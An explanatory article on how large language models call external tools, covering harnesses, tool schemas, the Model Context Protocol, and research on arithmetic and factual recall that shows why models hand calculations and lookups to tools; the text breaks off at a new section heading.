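# Tool use by large language models

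## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

When a large language model uses a tool, it writes a request, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to continue its answer. The software may be a calculator, a search engine, a code interpreter, a chess engine or a physics simulator. Chat assistants use tools to look things up on the web, and coding assistants use them for most of what they do, from opening files to running tests.

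A language model predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far, called the context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's parameters (or weights), which are numbers set during training that hold everything the model has learned.

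A language model therefore outputs only tokens. Writing "I have sent the email" does not send an email. The model's parameters stopped changing when training ended, so they do not contain today's weather. The model can try to multiply two large numbers by predicting the digits one after another, but it may get them wrong.

A language model calls a tool by writing a tool call, a piece of text that names the tool and gives its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A second program, which engineers call the harness, passes text to the model, checks the output for tool calls, executes them and puts the results into the context.

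### What counts as a tool

Researchers have used the word "tool" in several ways, and *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common definition. It defines a tool as a function through which a model can use a computer program that "runs externally to the LM" (the language model). A function here is anything that takes inputs and returns an output, and the model uses it by writing the call and the inputs. Long multiplication that a model works through in its own text is therefore not tool use, but running the same multiplication in a Python program is. Any kind of external program can qualify, including a small translation model that a larger model calls.

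Wang and colleagues group tools by what they do for the model:

- **Perception** tools bring in information from outside, as a function that returns the current time does.
- **Action** tools change something outside, for instance by publishing a post on a website.
- **Computation** tools work something out, and the calculator is the plainest example.

Many tools belong to more than one group. A search engine computes which documents match a query and also fetches them from the web, and a single database command can read records, do arithmetic on them and store the answer. The grouping is still useful because it separates a model that only calculates from one that interacts with the world. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with only computation tools is arguably not an "agent", a word they reserve for systems that perceive or act on their surroundings.

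### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for 48,271 × 9,365, and the developer has given the assistant a calculator. Before the question reaches the model, the harness supplies a definition of the tool. The definition is in JSON, a plain-text format that writes data as labelled fields between braces. Here is a calculator in the format of Anthropic's *Define tools*, where the original example is a weather lookup:

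```json
{
  "name": "calculator",
  "description": "Evaluate an arithmetic expression exactly.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "expression": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The expression, e.g. 12 * 7"
      }
    },
    "required": ["expression"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's software converts the calculator's definition into part of the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The model receives this as a few dozen more tokens of context.

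Then the user's question arrives and the model starts predicting. It might begin with a short remark to the user, or go straight to the call. The developer's program receives the call in this form, which follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "calculator",
  "input": { "expression": "48271 * 9365" }
}
```

The model has predicted, token by token, a tool name that appears in the definition and an expression whose digits appear in the question, but no arithmetic has happened yet. Lambert's textbook chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling* explains that the model generates the JSON as a string of ordinary tokens, usually between special formatting tokens that mark where a call begins and ends. Software on the provider's side recognises the markers and sorts the string into fields.

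Once the call is complete, generation stops. The response carries a field, `stop_reason`, with the value `tool_use`, and this is the harness's cue. It reads the name, finds the matching function in its own code and passes it the expression. The calculator returns 452057915. The harness wraps the number up with the identifier of the call it answers:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
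  "content": "452057915"
}
```

Nothing in the model waits during this interval, though people call it a pause. The harness sends a new request containing the whole conversation, with the call and the result at the end. The model predicts what comes next, most probably a sentence such as "48,271 × 9,365 = 452,057,915." This time the stop reason signals an ordinary end of turn, and the harness shows the sentence to the user. The sentence is still a prediction, but a much easier one, because the model can copy the nine digits from the context instead of predicting a product it has never seen.

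As long as the stop reason is `tool_use`, the harness runs the tools, appends the results and calls the model again. Lambert writes this loop in about ten lines of Python. When a tool fails, the harness can return the error message as the result, with a field that marks it as an error, and the model can write a corrected call.

For certain tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so several searches may take place before the developer's program receives anything. OpenAI's format uses different labels for the same parts. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model's request is a `function_call` with a `call_id`, and the developer's program answers with a `function_call_output` that has the same `call_id`. Older research systems used other formats. Toolformer, from 2023, wrote its calls in the middle of a sentence.

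### Descriptions, schemas and valid syntax

The calculator's definition has three parts. The name identifies the tool. The description explains in ordinary language what the tool does and, if the developer is careful, when to use it. The schema lists the inputs, called arguments, with the type of each and whether it is required. Claude never receives the code behind a tool, so it relies on the definition, the results of earlier calls, and whatever it learned in training about similar tools.

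That makes the wording important. OpenAI recommends that developers apply an "intern test" by asking whether a newcomer could use the function correctly with only the information that the model gets. If not, the text should answer the newcomer's questions. The company also advises against schemas that allow nonsensical calls. For example, a light switch function with separate `on` and `off` inputs allows a call that sets both to true, which a single input would prevent.

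OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, counts them against the model's context limit and bills for them as input. As a rough guide, it suggests that developers offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Its newer models can also search a larger catalogue and load only the definitions they need. In 2024, Wang and colleagues described a similar approach for collections of hundreds of tools, in which a separate retrieval program selects a shortlist for the model.

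Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact schemas. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. The guide gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a model predicts best what resembles its training.

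A model can still write a malformed call, with a bracket missing or a word where the schema asks for a number. Providers can prevent this with grammar-constrained sampling, which Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes. Each time the software picks the next token, it considers only tokens that keep the text valid under the schema. If a field accepts only `add`, `subtract`, `multiply` or `divide`, then after the opening quotation mark the software can pick only a token that begins one of those four words, whatever probabilities the model has assigned to other tokens. OpenAI offers the same guarantee in its strict mode, and also lets developers write their own grammar for tools that take free text instead of JSON.

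The guarantee covers only the form of a call. A calculator call for 48,217 × 9,365 with two digits swapped is still valid JSON and satisfies the schema.

### Several calls, in sequence or in parallel

When a request needs several calls that don't depend on each other's results, the model can write them all in a single turn, which is known as parallel calling. For example, if a user asks for the product of 48,271 and 9,365 and the weather in Paris, the model can call a calculator and a weather tool together. The harness runs both calls, perhaps at the same time, and returns each result with its call's identifier so that the model can match them.

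If the user instead wants to know which town has a population closest to the product, the model must multiply before it can search. It writes the first call and receives 452,057,915. Since no town is nearly that large, it may then write a second call to look up countries. Sequential calls need a round trip each, but each one can use earlier results. Wang and colleagues point out that real programs also nest calls, feeding one function's output directly into another, or repeat a call until it succeeds. A model with a code interpreter can do both in a single call by writing a short program.

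By default, the model's output determines whether it calls tools and how many calls it makes, but developers can partly control this. In OpenAI's interface, the `tool_choice` setting can require at least one call, force a call to a particular function, or forbid calls, and another setting limits the model to one call at a time.

### The Model Context Protocol

So far the developer who runs the harness has also written the tool, but these are often different parties. For example, a company that wanted AI applications to reach its database would once have needed a separate connector for each application, and each application would have needed a separate connector for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) introduced an open standard (MCP) meant to replace these custom connections with one protocol.

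The owner of a tool runs a program known as an MCP server. An application that wants to use it sends a `tools/list` request and receives definitions much like the one above, with a name, a description and an input schema. The application places them in its model's context. When the model writes a call, the application passes it on to the server as a `tools/call` request. For the multiplication, and leaving out some metadata, that request would read:

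```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "calculator",
    "arguments": { "expression": "48271 * 9365" }
  }
}
```

The result returns the same way, and the application adds it to the context. The model needs no information about the protocol, because it writes calls in the format its provider trained it on and the application translates them.

Connecting a model to software written by strangers brings risks that a calculator tool that developers write themselves does not. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it requires applications not to trust a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server.

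In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July 2026, every request carries all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of a server can handle the next one. In earlier versions, an application first had to open a session, which the server had to remember. A tool that has to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The next version is due on 30 March 2027.

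The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted the protocol since December 2025. In *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), two of its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, counted more than 700 million downloads of its software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Download counts include automated installations, so they overstate the number of people involved, but an eightfold rise is hard to explain by automation alone. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls also rose, reaching 98 times the January level in August 2026, but it doesn't give absolute numbers.

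These figures come from the protocol's own maintainers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, gives a more detached account in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*. He recalls that interest in MCP faded after a peak in 2025, once it became clear that a model with access to a command line could do most of the same things more flexibly. But a command line with internet access is risky and needs a strong model to use it. MCP tools are easier to audit and control, and small models on a laptop can use them reasonably well, which is why Willison came back to the protocol.

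### How models learn to call, and what can go wrong

Predicting ordinary text does not by itself teach a model to stop and write a tool call at the right moment. Developers teach this afterwards, in part through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case conversations that contain good tool calls. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training adjusts its parameters towards the attempts that earned a higher reward. Lambert assigns the basics, formatting calls and choosing tools, to fine-tuning, and regards reinforcement learning as the natural method for long tasks, where the reward may come only after a series of calls. With both methods, developers typically exclude the tool's output from what the model learns to predict, so training improves the calls without teaching the model to imitate the tool.

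Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Tool calls can occur within this reasoning. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes two 2025 models that the company trained to do this, so that a tool's result could change the reasoning instead of only supplying a figure for the final answer.

To answer correctly with a tool, a model needs three skills, and it can have one without the others. The first is deciding when to call the tool. A model may predict a plausible nine-digit number instead of using the calculator, or waste a round trip by calling it for 2 + 2. The second is writing the call correctly, with the right tool and the right inputs. Swapping the digits in 48,217 was a failure of this kind. The third is using the result. Even if the calculator returns 452,057,915, the model may miscopy it or ignore it in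 favour of its own guess. It may also accept an absurd result from a broken tool. A test that marks only the final answer doesn't show which skill failed, and each failure needs a different fix. Forcing a call, for example, doesn't help if the model then ignores the result, and strict syntax is no use to a model that never calls the tool.

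## Why hand a calculation to a tool instead of computing it?

Every tool call adds a round trip, so a model should gain something by making one. A model that predicts the digits of a long product directly usually gets some of them wrong, and writing out the working may take thousands of tokens. A calculator avoids both problems. A lookup tool stores facts the model would otherwise have to memorize, such as a stranger's birthplace, which it cannot work out from anything else it has learned.

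### Multiplying without a tool

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave several commercial and open models the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They score the difficulty of a problem by its "arithmetic load", which is the number of digits in the two factors times the number of those digits that are not zero. 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16, and two n-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 4n². For each model they then fitted a curve that turns load into a probability of a correct answer. Those curves imply the following accuracy on typed numbers without zeros:

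| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |

Two extra digits reduce every model's accuracy from above 90% to below 10%. The calculator example from the previous section, 48,271 × 9,365, has a load of 81, at which the curve gives GPT-5.4 about a 12% chance of a correct answer. The curves are rough, since load explains 64% of the variation in GPT-5.4's results and only 38% in Qwen3-VL-235B's. The models scored above 99% on separate checks of whether they could read the numbers, so misreading did not cause the errors.

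*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dziri and colleagues had found the same sharp drop in GPT-4, whose accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit. By these figures, the drop comes about one digit later in GPT-5.4.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate at much higher loads. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100, so Balter and colleagues extended its test to 400. Its accuracy began to slip at about 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each input format, while the others took minutes. The most likely explanation is that it wrote out the working.

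Newer models do well on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025). In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on multiplications of up to nine digits by nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30. But the product of the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, appears all over the web, so models may have memorized it. The fact that no model solved that problem in May 2025 is also weak evidence of improvement since then. The earlier run checked answers against a product that JavaScript had rounded, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong, and the older models were never retested.

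High average accuracy can also hide errors on easy problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. The paper says GPT-5.2's three-digit multiplication may be good enough for everyday shopping but advises caution in critical work.

Repeated attempts don't always correct a language model's arithmetic. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on sums and products of one to ten digits, with 32 attempts per problem. In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once. In base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6, on average, the models failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the multiplication problems. The method is the same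 in base 7 and the multiplication table is smaller, so the models evidently rely on familiarity with base 10 as well as on the method. A calculator or a short program doesn't depend on such familiarity.

The effect of repetition varied widely. DeepSeek-R1-14B got 14% of six-digit base-7 products right on the first attempt and solved 84% within 32 attempts. If every problem had the same 14% chance of being solved, 32 independent attempts would have solved 1 − 0.86³² = 99% of them, so some problems must have been much harder for the model than others. A smaller model from the same family solved none of the products with seven or more digits. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved when only one of the 32 answers is right, so someone still has to pick out that answer, and checking a product takes about as much work as computing it.

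### How the digits go wrong

Models make characteristic errors when they calculate unaided. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications written as "47 × 36 =" and limited the output to ten tokens, so the models had to answer without written working. About half the problems had two-digit factors, and the best model got 61% right overall. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were usually close, with a mean error of 1.1% of the true value. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 93% of the time, against 44% by chance. Most of its errors in the leading digits of the longest products were off by exactly one.

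Earlier interpretability work, which Bolton and colleagues summarise, offers a reason why language models make arithmetic errors. The models represent numbers as something like a set of waves. Slow waves carry a number's rough size, and fast ones carry its remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. A model that combines the two can get the size and parity of an answer right and still get a digit wrong. This pattern of wrong answers with the right parity was strong in only one of the three Qwen models and weaker in the other two. The Llama and Gemma models didn't show it, though they made so many errors that a pattern would be hard to see.

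In long multiplication, the middle digits of the answer should be the hardest to compute. For two four-digit numbers, the columns of the sum, from right to left, contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 single-digit products, and each column also receives a carry from the one on its right. A middle digit therefore depends on most of the digits in both factors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that models do struggle most with the middle digits. The order of writing adds to the difficulty, because a model writes the answer from left to right while carries travel from right to left. It therefore has to do much of the calculation internally before it writes the first digit.

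Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can in principle multiply multi-digit numbers, but ordinary training doesn't teach them to. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models of 2 to 12 layers to multiply two four-digit numbers. All of them scored below 1%. Training had settled on a solution that was better than similar ones but still bad, and more training did not improve it.

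For comparison, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model that had learned the task through implicit chain of thought, in which a model first learns with written steps that are gradually removed during training. This model stored partial products while processing earlier tokens and retrieved them when a later digit needed them. The researchers then added one extra training signal to the two-layer model that had failed. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, that model reached 99% accuracy, and its attention patterns showed similar storage and retrieval.

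*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the claim that multiplication is hard because distant digits depend on one another. Each step of the primary-school method involves only two digits and a carry. The paper instead attributes the difficulty to laying the problem out as a single line of text, and reports as evidence that five alternative architectures all fail with that layout. The disagreement matters less for tool use than it seems, because both explanations imply that multiplication is easy for a system that can store intermediate results, whether in a chain of thought or a calculator's memory, and hard for one that can't.

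Written steps help only if every step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer model of about 10.6 million parameters to split 983 × 43 into 900 × 40, 900 × 3 and so on. The model got the single-digit products and the zeros right, and could add two numbers almost perfectly. It still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, because the format required it to sum as many as nine partial products in one step, without running totals.

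Patil and colleagues found a similar limit in far larger models, from 8 to 235 billion parameters. They asked for sums of many single-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven models were perfect up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, even though answers within 0.5% of the truth counted as correct. Patil and colleagues call this an architectural limit that increasing model size cannot fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are evidence against this. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers involves adding up to a hundred digit products, and it solved most problems of nearly that size. The limit seems to apply to models that don't write down running totals.

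### What the working costs

Suppose a model does keep running totals. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one factor by every digit of the other, so two 20-digit numbers need 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit products. A line such as "7 × 6 = 42, plus 3 is 45" takes around ten tokens, which makes 4,000 tokens for the products alone. The model must then add twenty rows of about twenty digits each. With a code interpreter, the same job takes one line:

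```python
print(73918264519182736455 * 28471936562847193156)
```

Even if every digit is a separate token, the call takes fewer than 60 tokens, the result 40, and the tool definition a few dozen more. Doubling the length of the numbers doubles the length of the call but quadruples the working. A model could shorten the working by multiplying in blocks of two digits, which would need only 100 products. But it would have to reliably recall about 10,000 products of two-digit numbers, and Qwen3.5-2B got a third of the smallest problems wrong in the test by Bolton and colleagues.

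Generating tokens takes time and money, but the bigger problem is that errors compound. Balter and colleagues use a simple model in which each digit operation fails independently with probability p, so a calculation with N operations is correct with probability (1 − p)^N. With 400 products and an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of a correct answer is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. Reaching 99% would require an error rate of at most about one in 40,000, even without counting the additions. The formula ignores that real models sometimes correct their errors, but checking uses more tokens.

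### Putting the calculator inside the network

A third possibility is to build exact arithmetic into the model. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* mentions one such attempt, by Dugan and colleagues in 2024, among its proposed remedies for arithmetic errors. In this kind of design, an exact arithmetic module takes its inputs from the network's internal state, and its output influences the next token. The model writes no call for the harness to run, so there is no tool-call delay.

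Built-in modules have attracted far less work than tool calls because they do only the operations their designers chose and have to be fitted to each new model. A code interpreter works with any model that can write code, and it can do much more than multiply. The two-layer Chicago model is a learned version of the built-in module, with narrower limits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* notes that standard transformers rarely extend multiplication to numbers longer than those they trained on, whereas a calculator can handle longer numbers.

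### What a tool makes reachable

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) formalize these observations as theorems. They compare a text-only model with one that alternates between writing and running code, a practice known as tool-integrated reasoning.

The argument starts from the support of a model, which is the set of outputs that the model can produce for a given prompt with a probability above zero. An output here is a whole attempt, from the first word to the final answer, called a trajectory. Wu and colleagues had earlier argued that reinforcement learning keeps a text-only model on an "invisible leash", because training can only shift probability around inside the support that the model started with. Training raises the probability of attempts that earn a reward, but an attempt with zero probability never occurs, so it never earns one.

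Taken literally, the leash restricts very little, because a language model gives almost every token at least a tiny probability. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which contains only the outputs whose probability is at least some threshold ε. An attempt that would appear once in a trillion samples is then effectively out of reach.

The proof that a tool enlarges this set uses a random oracle, an idealised device from cryptography. Given a new input, the oracle returns a string of m random bits, and given the same input again it returns the same string. Suppose that a problem can only be solved by finding the oracle's output for some input x. A model with access to the oracle calls it and copies the result. A model without access must guess, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the two models are otherwise identical, then for any correct attempt y,

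P(y without the tool) = P(y with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ.

With m = 256, the output length of the common hash function SHA-256, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. It is then easy to choose an ε between the two probabilities, so that the attempt is in the empirical support of the tool-using model but not of the other model. The other half of the proof is that the tool-using model loses nothing, because it can always answer without making calls.

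The oracle proof is sound for information that nobody can derive, such as today's weather or an entry in a private database. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a product such as 48,271 × 9,365 isn't random and a text-only model can work it out step by step. The claim that the tool-using model loses nothing is true of what such a model could do if it ignored the tool. But a particular trained model may have become so inclined to write code that the probability of some good text-only solutions drops below ε.

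Lin and Xu therefore use a different argument for calculations, based on length. They group attempts by algorithm, so a Python loop and a written enumeration of the same cases count as one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one version of it that totals at most B tokens, including the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool.

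A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and so does one that checks a billion. A model working in text has to go through the numbers one by one. Similarly, a program can solve a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns by calling a library function, while a written solution has to describe hundreds of millions of arithmetic steps. Lin and Xu conclude that for any token budget, there is a problem size beyond which such a strategy is feasible with the tool and infeasible without it.

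Multiplication fits the pattern, although the program's length isn't quite constant because it has to include the numbers themselves. Lin and Xu set a limit of 16,384 tokens in their experiments. At the earlier estimate of ten tokens per digit product, the products for two 40-digit numbers take 16,000 tokens and barely fit, while those for two 41-digit numbers take 16,810 and don't fit. A tool call to multiply the 41-digit numbers would take about 90 tokens. Disputes about whether a model has failed to reason or has only run out of tokens depend on the same arithmetic, including one in 2025 over puzzle experiments by researchers at Apple.

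The theorem is about strategies, and a problem may have several. A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million by looping through them, which no text-only model could do within a sensible budget. But a text-only model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only one line. So a problem can be feasible even when one strategy for it isn't, and mathematics often provides a shorter one.

Both theorems are also existence results. They show that a tool puts more solutions within a model's reach, but they leave open whether the model will learn to call the tool at the right moment, write correct code or rely on the result. A model that never calls the tool satisfies the "loses nothing" half of the proof but gains nothing. Lin and Xu's model tended to make its first call late in its reasoning, so they devised a training method, ASPO, to encourage earlier calls.

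### A test on competition mathematics

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using 10,000 problems and three passes through them. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, of which they kept the 512 hardest whose answers a program could mark. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem. These are the resulting pass@k scores:

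| Test | k | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| | 16 | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| | 16 | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| | 16 | 72.3% | 55.7% |
| | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The tool-using model leads in every comparison. Of the 512 Omni-MATH problems, it solved about 79 (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts, and it failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. A model can gain a tool without losing any ability, but the nine failures suggest that training doesn't guarantee this. Some of them could be bad luck, since the 256 attempts were random.

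The AIME results at k = 256 are weaker evidence than the Omni-MATH comparison, which is larger. The AIME gaps are two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

Python can help even when a problem does not amount to a long computation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract and not solvable by computation) to 5 (solvable by a textbook algorithm). The tool-using model's advantage was largest on the problems rated highest, but it still led by about 9% at k = 256 on those rated 2.5 or lower.

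Their examples show how this can happen. One problem asks for how many pairs (m, n), each at most 100, a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b can fit in a circle of radius a + b, with a and b different. The model reasoned in text until it had an equation in one unknown:

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs for a change of sign, which shows that a solution exists. The program printed 940, and the model gave that as its answer. The model did the geometry itself, but it could not have checked 10,000 cases one by one in writing within the token limit.

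In a more abstract problem, about the roots of a pair of cubic equations, the model guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3. It tested the guess by having Python compute the roots in several other cases, found nothing that contradicted it, and went on to an algebraic argument.

A weakness of the experiment is its unclear baseline. Lin and Xu say they trained two models in the same way, one with Python and one with text only. In the pass@k results, however, they label the tool-using model "RL trained" and the other only "Qwen3 8B", which could mean either the trained text-only model or the original model without the extra training.

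If the text-only baseline is the original Qwen3-8B, the comparison mixes two changes, the tool and a round of reinforcement learning on 10,000 competition problems, and we can't tell how much each contributes to the lead. This matters most at k = 1, where the lead is 15 to 17 points, because such training raises the accuracy of a single attempt. It matters less at k = 256. Lin and Xu cite a finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning improves a text-only model's first attempt, but the original model often overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. If that held here too, the original Qwen3-8B would be a strong baseline at k = 256, and most of the 15.4% would remain in a fairer comparison, though this is an inference from other experiments. A clean design would compare four models, with and without Python and with and without the training.

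### Facts, and the space they take up

A model without a calculator can still work through a calculation, but a model that doesn't know where somebody was born can only guess unless it looks the answer up. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) examine how many such facts a model can hold in its parameters, and compare that with a model that queries a database. The version that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

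They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". Their lower bound is a counting argument. A model with P parameters of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. To be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least one state for each set. If there are N people, and each attribute a has Vₐ possible values, this gives

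P ≥ (N / b) × Σₐ log₂ Vₐ.

The number of parameters a model needs to memorize facts grows in proportion to the number of facts. In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each person has four attributes: a birthplace with 7 possible values, a birth date with 16,800, an address with 213 and an occupation with 100. The base-2 logarithms of these counts add up to about 31 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact. They cite evidence that language models store only about two bits of knowledge per parameter in practice. At that rate, each fact needs about four parameters.

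For a model with a database, they prove the opposite. A transformer with at most eight blocks (its repeated layers) can answer questions about any number of people, and its size depends only on the number of attributes. The proof describes how such a model would work. The early blocks recognise which attribute the question asks about. The model then writes the opening of a query, "FIND birthplace FOR", and copies the name from the question. When the database returns "Germany", the model copies the value into its answer. It doesn't need to have seen the name before, because the facts are stored in the database, which the proof assumes is complete and correct.

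Houliston and colleagues then trained small transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, from scratch to find the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Without a database, the minimum size grew by roughly eight parameters per fact, about twice what the bound gives at two bits per parameter. With a database, it also grew at first, but stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

Below that turning point of 1,000 facts, the models with a database still memorised the answers, and they did worse on a new database than a model that gives the same reply to every question. Above it, they learned the general rule for writing a query, which worked for people who had not appeared in training. The proof guarantees that a suitable model exists, but in the experiment training found one only when there were too many facts to memorise easily.

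The team also fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on between 500 and 50,000 new facts. Memorising the facts damaged other abilities, as measured by HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. Scores fell most for small models and large sets of facts, but even the larger models scored lower beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to query the database instead left scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts there were.

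A clear advantage of memorising is that the model answers without a query or a wait. Houliston and colleagues also found training for tool use slightly unstable, so they had to stop it early to avoid harm. Their facts are random, which makes them as hard to compress as possible. When they let members of a family share birthplaces and addresses, the memorising models needed fewer parameters. Real knowledge is full of such regularities, so the figure of eight parameters per fact shouldn't be applied to commercial models.

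The general trend does appear in real models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references and found that accuracy rises with the number of parameters and with how often a topic appears in the training data. For rare topics and small models, recall is at a floor, and the models fabricate references from a template. Larger models mainly improve on more obscure topics, since they already do well on popular ones. The fitted curve explains about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit it, so size and frequency are important but leave much unexplained. For a model with a search engine, a call is most likely to help on obscure topics.

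### Is arithmetic a matter of memory?

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) apply the memory argument to arithmetic. They consider a model that has to judge whether an equation a + b = c is true, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ such equations. Using an earlier theorem about learning, they argue that for a model without a tool to get close to the minimum error rate, the information it stores about its training examples must grow in proportion to M³. A model with a tool that checks the equation doesn't need to store any of this information, because it can ignore the examples and call the tool.

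The zero is right, but the M³ is hard to accept for addition, because one short rule settles all the equations, including sums a learner has never seen. All eight of Liu and colleagues' reasoning models could add ten-digit numbers, for which M³ is 10³⁰, far more than the number of parameters in any model. The M³ bound applies to a learner that memorises each sum separately. Houliston and colleagues' bound still holds, because their random birthplaces are separate items.

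Small models may nevertheless behave rather like that learner. Kang and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive on this point than their theorem. They had two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, check calculations with N three-digit numbers. As N grew, the smaller model's accuracy dropped sharply while the larger model's held steady. When the smaller model could write and run code, most of the drop disappeared.

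Kang and colleagues used code to choose among several attempted solutions to the same problem. A small model first writes code to check the calculations in each solution and discards those that fail, then scores the rest. With this procedure, a Llama model with one billion parameters outperformed one with eight billion on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the simple checking task, code helped the one-billion model most. It helped the three-billion model much less, because that model could already check the sums by reasoning in text.

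## Can instructions and examples in the prompt make a model use tools?

The simplest way to make a model call a tool is to describe the tool in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, such as the tool's name and what it does. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples, each with a question, a correct tool call, the result and the answer. After five solved problems that use a calculator, the model is likely to call the calculator for the sixth. A developer can add a tool this way in an afternoon and easily replace it later.

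In 2022 and 2023, researchers had high hopes for using instructions and examples in the prompt to make models use tools. The results with the models of the time were mostly disappointing, but current models often need only a tool definition.

### A router, a program and a loop

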